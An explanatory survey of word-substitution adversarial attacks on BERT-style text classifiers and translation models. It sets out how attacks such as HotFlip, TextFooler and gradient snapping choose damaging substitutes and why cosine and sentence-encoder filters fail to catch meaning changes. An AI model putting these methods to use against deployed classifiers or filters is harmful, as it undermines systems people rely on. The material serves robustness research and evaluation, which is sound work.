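*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) gives evidence that the formula's overestimate, seen in the toy case, is not the only reason distant words look damaging. The paper's attacks use no gradient. They replace a word with the closest, the farthest or a random one of its 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted space. The attacks targeted BERT models that judge film reviews or decide how two sentences relate logically (the SNLI dataset).

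The constrained versions allowed only neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 and the same part of speech. They also required a BERTScore of at least 0.9, which compares whole sentences using BERT's embeddings. The table gives attack success rates.

| Task and setting | Closest | Random | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, no constraints | 55.5% | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| SNLI, no constraints | 58.0% | 70.0% | 81.0% |
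| Film reviews, constrained | 11.1% | 11.5% | 12.3% |
| SNLI, constrained | 7.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |

Without constraints, choosing the farthest neighbour raised the success rate by about 23 percentage points on both tasks. It also took fewer substitutions. On film reviews, the attack changed 27% of the words with the farthest neighbours and 30% with the closest. So attackers have a reason to prefer dissimilar words even if their estimate of the loss is perfectly accurate.

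This does not directly confirm the HotFlip formula, because Berger and colleagues measured distance in the counter-fitted space, not BERT's own. Some of the extra successes may also be spurious, since a word's fiftieth neighbour can mean something quite different.

With constraints, the choice of neighbour hardly mattered because there were seldom many candidates. At a minimum cosine of 0.9, a word in the counter-fitted space has 0.72 neighbours on average. Words with at least one neighbour have 2.63 on average, which implies that nearly three-quarters of the vocabulary has none. With so few candidates, a gradient can't improve much on a random choice.

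### What was left of HotFlip under a similarity limit

When Ebrahimi and colleagues moved from characters to words, they needed to rule out swaps that reverse the meaning, such as "bad" for "good" in "this was a good movie". They therefore allowed a swap only if it met these conditions:

- The cosine similarity between the two words' embeddings is above 0.8, an angle of less than 37 degrees.
- The two words have the same part of speech.
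- The original word is not a stop-word, a very common word such as "the" or "of", because few replacements for these leave the sentence grammatical.
- The two words are not forms of the same word, as "walk" and "walked" are.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on a sentiment classifier for film reviews, using the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). They found only 41 adversarial examples that met the constraints, each with one or two changed words. This was 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. They attribute the low number to the strictness of the constraints and conclude that such examples pose less of a threat to word-level models.

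The character version had been far more successful. On news articles, it made a classifier assign at least 90% confidence to a wrong topic for more than 90% of the articles it attacked. The two experiments used different classifiers and datasets, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the similarity rules.

Several of the word swaps that passed the cosine test look reasonable. In a negative review that called "Enigma" a good name for an obtuse film, the attack changed "good" to "terrific", and the classifier's prediction switched to positive. The praise for the title is warmer, but the review is still plainly negative. Another swap replaced "exudes" with "infuses" in a complaint that an actor "exudes none of the charm" his audience expects. This swap also passed the test, but it reads like a mistake.

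*OutFlip* (Choi, Shin and colleagues, 2021) restates the word-level attack as a constrained maximisation, which chooses the swap with the largest HotFlip score among those that meet a minimum similarity and match the original word's part of speech. It then reverses the similarity limit to produce training data for dialogue systems. These systems sort requests into types, such as booking a restaurant or playing music, and also need to recognise requests they don't support.

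OutFlip takes a supported request and finds the word that matters most to the classifier. It ranks the vocabulary by gradient and selects the 1% of words with the lowest estimated loss, since the aim is for the classifier to keep its original answer. It then removes every word whose cosine similarity with the original word is 0.3 or more and picks one of the rest at random. If the classifier still assigns the old request type, Choi and colleagues add the altered sentence to the training data as an unsupported request.

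Distance also increases the size of the score when a move points against the gradient, making a negative score more negative. OutFlip relies on the extreme end of the ranking containing many dissimilar words. On SNIPS, an English dataset with seven request types, training on the resulting sentences raised one classifier's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 34 to 80 when the classifier knew only a quarter of the types. The benefit was smaller when it knew more of them, and some scores fell on a Korean dataset. HotFlip and OutFlip use the same gradient, and the similarity limit largely determines whether the output is a near-synonym or an unrelated word.

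### Moving the vector and snapping to a token

An attacker can also adjust the embedding directly instead of scoring whole tokens. The attack follows the gradient in small steps, recomputing it along the way, and then replaces the final vector with that of the nearest real token. This avoids HotFlip's long extrapolation, but the replacement introduces a different error because the best vector usually doesn't belong to any token.

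In the toy case, the loss is highest at u = 0.83, with a gain of 0.42. If the vocabulary has tokens at 0, 0.2 and 2, the nearest to 0.83 is the one at 0.2, and the gain drops to 0.176. Without the token at 0.2, the nearest is the original word at 0, so the attack changes nothing. With tokens at 0, 1.6 and 2, the nearest is the one at 1.6, which gives a gain of only 0.064 and is almost twice as far from the original word as the optimum at 0.83.

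Twice is also the maximum if the attack snaps by Euclidean distance. Let p be the point that the vector has reached. The original word w is always available as a token, so the nearest token v cannot be farther from p than w is. By the triangle inequality:

‖e_v − e_w‖ ≤ ‖e_v − p‖ + ‖p − e_w‖ ≤ 2‖p − e_w‖

Keeping the movement below 0.5 therefore guarantees a substitute within a distance of 1. But the same inequality means that the vector must move at least half the distance to another token before the word can change. In a sparse region, an attack that makes small movements keeps returning the original word, and one that moves far enough to change the word may select an unrelated one. Choosing the nearest token by cosine similarity removes the guarantee, because cosine ignores the lengths of the vectors.

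Su and colleagues warn that gradient descent in the embedding space can produce solutions far from any valid text. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in language models trained to reason step by step, projecting a learned vector onto real tokens often introduced too much error for the vector to keep its effect.

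Snapping can still work if the attack does it repeatedly and checks the result each time. Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, used it to force a chosen word into a translation. Their attack runs as follows:

1. Find the position in the translation where the chosen word would be easiest to insert.
2. Move the source sentence's embeddings a step along the gradient of a combined objective, which rewards inserting the word and penalises cosine distance from the original tokens.
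3. Snap each vector to the token with the highest cosine similarity, measured in the embedding space of a language model based on GPT-2.
4. Translate the new sentence, and stop if the chosen word appears.
5. Otherwise repeat, starting from the snapped sentence if it is new and from the unsnapped vectors if the attack has already tried it.

The attack starts each step from the vectors it had before snapping them to the nearest tokens. Small movements can then accumulate until they reach a different token, so the attack doesn't keep returning to the same sentence. Sadrizadeh and colleagues measured closeness in a language model's embedding space because they doubted that the translation model's own embeddings would preserve meaning.

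The attack inserted the French word for "war" into 99% of English-to-French translations. The average similarity between the original and altered English sentences was 0.83, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which represents a whole sentence as one vector. An earlier attack, Seq2Sick, which measures similarity in the translation model's own space, succeeded 87% of the time with an average similarity of 0.73. When the target was the second most likely word at some position, which is easier to insert, similarity was about the same for both attacks, at 0.91 and 0.92.

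This method penalises low similarity but sets no minimum, so a large enough gain can outweigh a change of meaning. Larger gradient steps or a smaller penalty raised the success rate and lowered similarity. In one published example, a politician asks for a guarantee that no rescue money will go on "additional bureaucracy", and the attack changes "bureaucracy" to "workforce". The French translation then contains the target word "programme", but the politician is now asking for something different in the English sentence.

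Berger and colleagues adapted the same idea for an attacker who can't see the gradient. Their method, DiscreteZOO, tries a sample of neighbouring words and uses the changes in the model's output to estimate a useful direction. It then moves the word's vector in that direction and replaces the result with the nearest token by cosine similarity. Without constraints, DiscreteZOO succeeded on 98% of film reviews with about 119 queries each, while a greedy search succeeded on all of them with about 1,112. Under the strict constraints, both methods succeeded on only about 20% of reviews, with about 35 queries or fewer.

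## Why dissimilar words pass a word-level filter

A minimum similarity is meant to stop attacks from using the distant words that do the most damage, but many words with a different meaning still meet it. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives an example from a public collection of attacks run with TextAttack, in which TextFooler changed the news item "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight" to "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline for Hummanitarian Spaceflight". TextAttack's version of TextFooler requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 for every substitution, so "remit" must have met that minimum as a substitute for "team".

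### Most neighbours are not synonyms

TextFooler takes up to 50 neighbours for each word. Few words have that many synonyms, so the list fills up with nearby words that aren't synonyms. A strict distance limit would leave many lists empty. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used GeneticAttack's rule of at most eight neighbours within a fixed distance, and 24,389 of the 50,000 words in its vocabulary had no neighbours.

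Chiang and Lee counted the types of words in the candidate lists. They used articles from AG-News, a collection of news items on four topics, that TextFooler had already attacked. For each word that TextFooler had replaced, they drew 30 candidates from each of three sources: the counter-fitted vectors, BERT with the word hidden (mask-infilling), and BERT with the word visible (reconstruction). They then used WordNet to sort the candidates into types. The table gives the average number of each type in a list of 30.

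| Source of candidates | Matched-sense synonyms | Synonyms in another sense | Antonyms | Inflected or derived forms | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

A matched-sense synonym is a synonym for a word as it is used in its sentence. The counter-fitted lists contain the most of these, but they average 0.22 per list, so at least 78% of the lists contain none. When a word's list contains none, no ranking of its 30 candidates could have produced one.

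The lists of counter-fitted neighbours mix plausible and implausible substitutes. For "private" in the spaceflight headline, they include "confidential" and "personal", but also "camera", "soldier" and "fenced". For "team", they include "squad" and "group", but also "appliance", "computers" and "chore".

Chiang and Lee acknowledge that they used WordNet as the standard and did not ask people to rate the "others", some of which could be acceptable substitutes that WordNet doesn't list as synonyms. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed crowdworkers 100 of TextFooler's substitutions with some of the surrounding text and asked whether each one preserved the meaning. On a seven-point scale where 5 meant "somewhat agree", 24% of the substitutions averaged above 5. By Chiang and Lee's count, only about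 9% of TextFooler's substitutions on AG-News were synonyms or related forms. The two samples differ, but the gap suggests that WordNet misses a fair number of acceptable words, although about three-quarters of the substitutions shown to crowdworkers still fell short of that rating.

Attackers seldom shorten the list to remove bad candidates because, as Chiang and Lee note, this often lowers the success rate.

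### One vector for several senses

In the film review "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something. WordNet lists only "commend" as a synonym for that sense. When a travel agent recommends staying at home, the word means to push for something, and its synonyms are "urge" and "advocate". Only "commend" would preserve the meaning of the review, but a static embedding represents both senses of "recommend" with a single vector.

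Suppose a word has two equally common senses, with the synonyms for one in the direction (1, 0) and the synonyms for the other in the direction (0, 1). If training puts the word halfway between them, at (1, 1), its cosine similarity to both groups is 0.71. A threshold of 0.7 accepts both groups and a threshold of 0.75 rejects both, so no threshold accepts only the synonyms for the intended sense.

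If the first sense is more common, the word's vector might be (2, 1) instead. Its cosine similarity is then 0.89 to synonyms for the first sense and 0.45 to synonyms for the second. A threshold of 0.5 accepts only synonyms for the first sense, even in a sentence that uses the second.

The neighbours of "sets" in the spaceflight headline are also mixed, including "establishes" and "determines" but also "betting", "gambling" and "toys". Counter-fitting may add to the problem because it pulls listed synonyms together regardless of the sense in which they are synonyms.

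WordNet separates a word's senses, but the PWWS attack, which takes its candidates from WordNet, pools the synonyms for all of them. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 substitutions from 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT model trained on AG-News. Of these, 20.2% were synonyms in the same sense as the original word, 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense, and about 3.8% were inflected or derived forms. In one article, "around the world" became "around the cosmos", and "blood" became "lineage" in a passage about a scientist who had analysed a poisoned politician's blood.

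These percentages depend on an automatic tool that predicted each word's sense, and its mistakes would put some substitutions in the wrong category. A separate count in the paper's appendix gives 16.2% and 73.2% for the first two categories. Synonyms listed under different senses can also be interchangeable in practice. The share of bad substitutions may therefore be below 75%, though "cosmos" and "lineage" show that the problem is real.

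An attacker who uses WordNet could avoid much of this by first identifying the word's sense in context and then taking only the synonyms listed for that sense, as Chiang and Lee recommend. Static vectors have no sense labels, so an attacker who uses them would need another way to identify the sense.

### Which mistakes the cosine score catches

Many bad candidates would do no harm if the filters removed them. But TextFooler's final substitutions on AG-News contained almost the same mixture as the unfiltered lists of 30 neighbours:

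| Type of word | Share of the 30 neighbours | Share of final substitutions |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-sense synonyms | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Synonyms in another sense | 3.4% | 3.3% |
| Inflected or derived forms | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Others | 90.7% | 90.9% |

TextFooler draws from 50 neighbours, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, its word threshold, part-of-speech check and sentence check together did not noticeably raise the share of synonyms.

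A threshold can only work if valid words score higher than invalid ones. Chiang and Lee tested this by mixing matched-sense synonyms with one type of invalid word at a time and checking how well cosine similarity in the counter-fitted space separated them. They used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), where precision is the share of accepted words that are valid and recall is the share of valid words that are accepted. Lowering the threshold raises recall but tends to lower precision, because more invalid words are accepted too. The AUPR summarises this trade-off over all thresholds.

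For example, suppose two valid words score 0.9 and 0.6, and two invalid words score 0.8 and 0.5. A threshold of 0.9 accepts only the first valid word, so precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. Accepting the second valid word requires lowering the threshold to 0.6, which also lets in one invalid word, so precision falls to 2/3. The average of the two precisions, 0.83, is a common estimate of the AUPR. A perfect filter has an AUPR of 1, and random guessing gives about 0.5 when valid and invalid words are equally numerous.

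| Invalid words mixed with matched-sense synonyms | AUPR |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 0.627 |
| Inflected or derived forms | 0.433 |

The result for antonyms is partly circular because Chiang and Lee looked up antonyms in WordNet, which was also one of the sources that Mrkšić and colleagues used when they moved antonyms apart. The score of 0.980 is therefore weak evidence about opposites that appear on no list. In attacks on film reviews, TextFooler replaced "worst" with "greatest" and "annoys" with "excites", probably because counter-fitting had never separated those pairs.

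Random words are also an easy test, because an attack draws its candidates from the nearest neighbours, not the whole vocabulary. Chiang and Lee give no AUPR for the "others", which make up nine-tenths of the candidates. A threshold of 0.5 probably removes few of them, since the mixture of candidates stays the same.

An AUPR below 0.5 for inflected and derived forms means that these forms tend to score higher than true synonyms. A stricter threshold therefore tends to remove synonyms first and keep words like "voted" for "vote". Morris and colleagues built a stricter version of TextFooler with a minimum word similarity of 0.9. In a story about a Venezuelan election, it changed "world oil market" to "world oil marketed". The two words are closely related, but the substitution makes the phrase ungrammatical.

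Some words with different meanings are very close in embedding space. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) lists the closest word pairs from several attacks on film reviews, measured in a counter-fitted space. TextFooler's five closest include "awful" and "terrible", but also "eight" and "six", and "two" and "three". For PSO, which takes its candidates from HowNet, they include "positive" and "negative". A threshold strict enough to reject these pairs would also reject most of the good synonyms that the same attacks used.

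### The search looks for damage

TextFooler and GeneticAttack (Alzantot and colleagues) mostly choose the most damaging word that passes the filter, not the one closest to the original. Hauser and colleagues found that all four attacks they examined tended to favour words with low cosine similarity.

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowdworkers to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing individual words in film reviews while preserving the meaning and keeping the grammar correct. The participants saw how each attempt affected the classifier's prediction. The researchers collected 170 altered reviews and, for comparison, ran four automated attacks on the same original reviews.

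In the 2022 follow-up, Mozes and colleagues measured the distance (1 − cosine similarity) between each new word and the one it replaced. They included only texts that had kept their sentiment, according to independent raters.

| Attacker | Average distance | Equivalent cosine | How many times rarer the new word was |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneticAttack (2019 version) | 0.44 | 0.56 | 4.5 |
| People | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.8 |
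| TextFooler | 0.57 | 0.43 | 12 |
| PSO | 0.66 | 0.34 | 11 |
| BAE | 0.69 | 0.31 | 7 |

The last column gives typical ratios of word frequency, converted from average differences in log frequency. People's substitutes were closer to the original words than those of every attack except GeneticAttack, and less unusual than those of any attack. PSO and BAE have no word-level similarity limit, so their large distances are expected. TextFooler has one, but its substitutes were still more distant than people's.

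TextFooler's average cosine should not be as low as 0.43 if every substitution had to reach 0.5. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy. The attack and the measurement may have used different vectors, since TextAttack loads files labelled Paragram and the researchers describe theirs as counter-fitted GloVe. The ranking of the five attackers is more reliable than the exact distances, because it is the same with ordinary GloVe vectors.

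People also chose more distant words in texts that fooled the classifier (average distance 0.52) than in texts that didn't (0.44). This fits Berger and colleagues' finding that distant neighbours do more damage.

Some participants changed the meaning despite the instructions, for example by replacing "best" with "worst" or "love" with "hate". In the 2021 experiment, Mozes and colleagues found that only 58% of the human texts that fooled the classifier kept their original sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler and 86% for GeneticAttack. The distances in the table leave out the texts whose sentiment changed, so they don't show that closer words are less safe. The percentages do suggest that trying to change a classifier's answer pushes both people and algorithms towards changes that also alter the correct answer.

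Choosing substitutes by how much they disrupt the classifier's prediction also favours rare words. On AG-News, Hauser and colleagues found that the words TextFooler replaced appeared a median of 736 times in the classifier's training data, compared with 18 times for their replacements. The classifier therefore had little chance to learn what the replacements mean.

Most of the replacements were also more typical of other topics. About 67% of the original words had their highest relative frequency in articles on the correct topic, compared with 25% of the replacements, which is the rate expected by chance with four topics.

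A similarity limit may even push attacks towards rare words. BERT-Attack, which has the weakest constraints of the four attacks, used much more common substitutes than the others, with a median of 344 appearances. Hauser and colleagues suggest that it could find damaging substitutes among common words, whereas the other attacks had to choose from a narrower set and relied on words that were rare in the model's training data.

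Attacks can take similarity into account at a later stage. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes an attack that first replaces randomly chosen words with random synonyms, up to 30% of the text, until the classifier makes a mistake. It then restores original words, starting with those that bring the text closest to the original, and stops before the classifier's answer becomes correct again. This step removes unneeded substitutions but doesn't improve the ones that remain.

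### Acceptable substitutions add up

A word-level threshold applies to each substitution separately and doesn't limit how many there are. Suppose TextFooler makes its usual nine or so substitutions in a news article, and each has a 90% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others. The chance that all nine are acceptable is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. For nine out of ten texts to contain only acceptable substitutions, each substitution would need a 98.8% chance of being acceptable.

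The assumption of independence matters. As many as 90% of texts could be free of bad substitutions if these all fell in the same texts, but only 10% would be if no text contained more than one.

Hauser and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate how many successful attacks preserve meaning throughout. They let q be the share of individual substitutions that raters accepted and p(i) the share of attacks that change i words:

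share of valid attacks ≈ p(1) × q + p(2) × q² + p(3) × q³ + …

For TextFooler, q was 0.24, and the estimate was about 4% of successful attacks. Most of those must have changed only one or two words, because the chance with nine substitutions is about three in a million. The estimate was slightly lower for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that substitutions in the same text aren't independent, but they expect their estimates to be too high. One reason they give is that people are probably less willing to accept several changes together than each one separately. The estimates could also be too low, because if some texts are easier to alter than others, the acceptable substitutions will cluster in those texts and more texts will pass than the formula predicts. The 4% figure is therefore rough. But since only a quarter of individual substitutions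 are acceptable, the true share of texts that pass can't be above about 24% unless the acceptable substitutions are concentrated in texts with few changes.

The 4% can be consistent with the 93% of TextFooler's successful film reviews that kept their sentiment in the 2021 experiment, because the two studies used different texts and measured different things. Hauser and colleagues estimated how often every substitution preserves the meaning, while the 93% comes from people's ratings of how positive or negative each review was. A review can lose its exact meaning in several places and still be plainly negative.

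### Drift from repeated substitutions

An attack that replaces the same word repeatedly can drift away from the original if it compares each new word only with the one it replaces. Two equal steps in the same direction double the angle, so if each step has a cosine similarity of c, the second replacement's similarity to the original word can be as low as 2c² − 1.

| Minimum cosine for each step | Lowest cosine after two steps | Lowest cosine after three steps |
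|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | −0.73 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

Even with a strict threshold of 0.9, two successive substitutions can reach a word that the filter would have rejected as a direct substitute for the original. With a threshold of 0.5, two steps can end 120 degrees from the original, farther than an unrelated word at 90 degrees.

Drift this large requires real words in the right places, but long chains of neighbours do exist. Jia and colleagues considered a model that treats all neighbours under GeneticAttack's candidate rule as the same word. Linking neighbours, neighbours of neighbours and so on put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in a single group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Counter-fitting had moved listed antonyms apart, but a series of small steps still connected them. The chain from "good" to "terrible" may be too long for an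 attack to follow, since GeneticAttack runs for at most 20 generations.

Jia and colleagues identified word-level drift in the original GeneticAttack, which looked up neighbours for the current altered text and could change the same word repeatedly. Their version bases the allowed substitutes on the original text and forbids repeated changes. TextFooler also avoids this drift because it visits each word only once.

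TextAttack reverses this difference by forbidding repeated changes in its version of the original GeneticAttack and allowing them in its version of Jia and colleagues' faster attack. Mozes and colleagues used the latter version in their 2021 experiment, so drift may have contributed to GeneticAttack's average distance of 0.44.

Drift can also affect a sentence-level similarity score. Jin and colleagues describe TextFooler's sentence check as a comparison with the source text, but in their pseudocode each new version only has to be similar to the previous one. Hauser and colleagues found the same behaviour in the implementation they ran and measured its effect by comparing with the original text instead. They kept the word threshold at 0.5 and the sentence threshold, where there was a sentence check, at 0.878.

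| Sentence check | Attack success rate on AG-News | Attack success rate on Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| Against the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Against the original text | 25.0% | 49.2% |

The check was almost useless when it compared each version with the previous one. Comparing each version with the original text instead, at the same threshold, prevented most of the successful attacks on AG-News and nearly half of those on Yelp.

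## Checking the whole sentence with a sentence encoder

A word-level limit compares two words regardless of the sentence they appear in, so many attacks also compare the whole text before and after a change. They encode both versions with a sentence encoder, a model that maps a whole sentence to one vector, and reject the change if the cosine similarity of the two vectors is below a threshold. Most attacks use the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which represents a text of any length with 512 numbers.

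This filter could in principle catch mistakes that a word-level limit misses, such as replacing "blood" with "lineage" in the article about a poisoning, because the encoder also processes the surrounding words. But one substitution changes so little of a text that the score usually stays high whatever the new word means.

### What the filter compares

Some attacks encode the whole text. Others use a window, which keeps seven words on each side of the latest substitution and ignores the rest, so the encoder compares 15 words with 15 words. Attacks also differ in whether they compare the new text with the original or with the version just before the latest substitution. Chiang and Lee list these settings:

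| Attack | Encoder | Minimum cosine | Text encoded | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | USE | 0.878 | 15-word window | Original |
| BAE | USE | 0.936 | 15-word window | Previous version |
| CLARE | USE | 0.7 | 15-word window | Original |
| A2T | DistilBERT | 0.9 | 15-word window | Original |
| BERT-Attack | USE | At most 0.7, depending on the dataset | Whole text | Original |

The entry for TextFooler doesn't match TextAttack's code. That code compares each new version with the previous one, as does the implementation that Hauser and colleagues ran.

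TextAttack can also skip the check for texts shorter than the window by giving them a score of 1. Its version of TextFooler turns this option on, so a text of 14 words or fewer passes automatically. For such a text, only the word-level limit and the part-of-speech rule restrict what a substitute can mean.

### A missing division by π

TextFooler's sentence threshold is nominally 0.5, which looks loose, but an error in its code makes it much stricter. The code was meant to use angular similarity, which depends on the angle θ between the two vectors, measured in radians:

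angular similarity = 1 − θ/π

This equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 0 when they point in opposite directions. According to a comment in TextAttack's source code, TextFooler's code mistakenly omits the division by π. It therefore accepts a change when 1 − θ is at least 0.5, which limits θ to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. TextAttack uses the correct formula and keeps the same limit by setting the threshold to 1 − 0.5/π, or about 0.841. The cosine of 0.5 radians is 0.878, the figure in Chiang and Lee's list.

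| Meaning of a threshold of 0.5 | Largest angle | Minimum cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Angular similarity, 1 − θ/π | 90° | 0 |
| Cosine similarity | 60° | 0.5 |
| TextFooler's code, 1 − θ | 29° | 0.878 |

With the correct formula, a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted texts whose vectors are at right angles, so the filter would have rejected almost nothing.

The error has made later descriptions of the attack hard to compare. The limit in TextFooler's code is stricter than the minimum cosine of 0.8 in another attack, TextBugger, but Morris describes TextFooler's 0.5 as the lower of the two. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compares defences against word substitution and gives its limit as a minimum cosine of 0.84. That appears to be TextAttack's angular threshold mislabelled as a cosine. A cosine of 0.84 would allow an angle of 33 degrees instead of 29. The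 software may still have applied the stricter limit, because TextAttack's USE constraint measures angular similarity by default.

BAE's figure of 0.936 may have the same origin. Zhan and colleagues list BAE's threshold as 0.8, and 1 − 0.2/π is 0.936. If 0.936 is an angular score, the minimum cosine is 0.98.

### Longer texts hide substitutions

A simple model of an encoder shows why the length of the text matters. Suppose that every word has a vector of length 1 at right angles to the vectors of all other words (the vectors are then called orthonormal), and that the encoder represents a text of n different words by the average of their vectors. Replacing one word with an unrelated one leaves n − 1 words in common. The dot product of the two averages is (n − 1)/n², and each average has a length of 1/√n, so:

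cosine = ((n − 1)/n²) / (1/n) = (n − 1)/n

Replacing k of n words with unrelated ones gives a similarity of (n − k)/n, the share of words that stay the same. In this model, a sentence threshold limits how much of the text an attack may change, and a minimum of 0.7 lets it replace 30% of the words with anything.

If the new word has a cosine similarity of c with the word it replaces, the sentence score is (n − 1 + c)/n. The table compares an unrelated word (c = 0) with a close neighbour (c = 0.7). The last column shows how many unrelated words could replace originals before the score fell below TextFooler's limit of 0.878.

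| Words encoded | Score with one unrelated word | Score with one close neighbour | Unrelated words allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.994 | 6 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 24 |

Replacing one word with an unrelated one lowers the similarity by 0.07 in a 15-word window but by only 0.02 in a 50-word text. The difference between a good substitute and a bad one also shrinks as the text gets longer. Morris and colleagues set a minimum of 0.98 based on human ratings. That minimum would require a close neighbour in a 15-word window but allow an unrelated word in a 50-word text.

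Real encoders only approximate this model. Their word vectors aren't at right angles, some words affect the result more than others, and word order can matter. But the length effect still occurs in practice. Morris notes that a single swap affects the similarity score less as the input grows, and Chiang and Lee found much higher scores when they encoded whole news articles instead of windows.

A window reduces the length effect, but it often cuts sentences off. Morris encoded entire inputs because the similarity models he tested had been trained on full inputs.

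The model also helps explain why the choice of comparison text mattered so much in Hauser and colleagues' experiment, where comparing with the original instead of the previous version prevented most of TextFooler's successes on AG-News. TextFooler changes about nine of the 39 words in an average article. If the changes are evenly spread, a 15-word window contains about four of them by the end. Comparing that window with the original gives a score of 11/15, or 0.73, well below the limit. The previous version always differs by only one word, so comparing with it gives at least 0.93, even if every substitute is unrelated to the word it replaced.

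### How USE responds to good and bad substitutes

Chiang and Lee tested whether USE gives lower scores to substitutions that change the meaning. They took AG-News articles that TextFooler had attacked and made between one and ten substitutions, in random order, at the positions where it had replaced words. Each altered article used only one type of substitute, which could be synonyms in the right sense, synonyms in another sense, inflected or derived forms, antonyms, or random common or rare words. They encoded a 15-word window around the latest substitution and compared it with the original.

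The average score fell as the number of substitutions rose, but the type of word often made little difference:

- Antonyms scored almost the same as synonyms.
- Synonyms in the wrong sense scored as high as synonyms in the right sense.
- Inflected and derived forms scored highest.
- Random common words kept the score roughly above 0.80, even after ten substitutions.

If ten substitutions were spread evenly through an article, a window would contain about four changed words, and the averaging model predicts a score of about 0.73 for that many. USE therefore seems even less sensitive to unrelated words than the averaging model. Chiang and Lee point out that attacks often set their thresholds at about 0.85 or lower, which would rarely reject even random words.

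Individual scores for the different types overlapped heavily after both one and eight substitutions, so no single threshold could separate the valid words from the invalid ones. Chiang and Lee find this unsurprising because most sentence encoders are not trained to tell apart sentences that share most of their words.

Inflected forms scored highest, so a strict sentence threshold favours them, as a strict word-level threshold does, even though they often break the grammar. A grammar checker could remove the ungrammatical ones, but LanguageTool, the checker in the stricter version of TextFooler, misses many of them. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which LanguageTool found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per sentence. It flagged no errors in a headline that began "IBM to hires even more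 new workers".

Training on human similarity ratings helped somewhat with antonyms. A2T's encoder is a version of DistilBERT trained further on STS-B, a collection of sentence pairs with such ratings. It separated antonyms from synonyms better than USE did, as did a similar model based on DistilRoBERTa. The DistilBERT model still could not reliably tell synonyms in the right sense from those in the wrong sense. Training newer, general-purpose encoders on more text did not fix the problem. The scores from all-MiniLM-L12-v2, which had been trained on a billion text pairs, closely resembled those from USE. Chiang and Lee also judged it nearly impossible to filter out invalid words with all-mpnet-base-v2, then the best encoder in a widely used software package.

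### When the filter makes the mistake

Morris gives an example from SNLI, where a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. The premise is "Two bearded men sit side by side", and the hypothesis "Two men are sitting down" follows from it. An attack changed the hypothesis to "Two women are standing down". The victim model's prediction changed from entailment to contradiction, and USE gave the altered text a similarity of 0.93.

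An ordinary attack would count this as an error by the victim model, but the new hypothesis does contradict the premise, so the error was USE's. Morris calls such a text a second-order adversarial example, meaning one that fools the similarity model used as the constraint, whatever the victim model does. A first-order example fools the victim model but not the similarity model, which correctly rates the meaning as preserved.

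The score of 0.93 may be partly due to the input's length. Morris encoded entire inputs, so the unchanged premise probably contributed to the score. The two sentences have only 12 words together, so TextAttack's version of TextFooler would not have checked this pair.

A second-order example need not change the victim model's output. In a negative film review, Morris's attack replaced "please" with "displease", "love" with "hate" and "young" with "old". The model still correctly classified the review as negative. The original and altered reviews describe different audiences with opposite reactions, yet their USE similarity was 0.92. Morris gives a first-order example from a different attack on the same review, which replaced "however" with "still" and "disgust" with "horror". That version scored 0.96, and the model classified it as positive. A similarity threshold of 0.9 would accept both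 altered reviews.

### Measuring how easily a filter is fooled

Morris wanted to measure how well a similarity model lets first-order examples through while keeping second-order examples out. He ran two attacks at each of many thresholds:

1. The first attack tries to fool a victim model. It replaces words with WordNet synonyms and requires the altered text to meet the similarity threshold.
2. The second attack ignores the victim and tries to fool the similarity model. It replaces at least three words with WordNet antonyms and succeeds if the similarity still meets the threshold.

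Both attacks also used the language model GPT-2 to reject words that were much less probable in context than the originals.

Morris's constraint robustness curve plots the first attack's success rate against the second's, with one point for each threshold. With a good similarity model, the first attack succeeds often at thresholds where the second still rarely does, so the curve rises steeply and has a large area under it.

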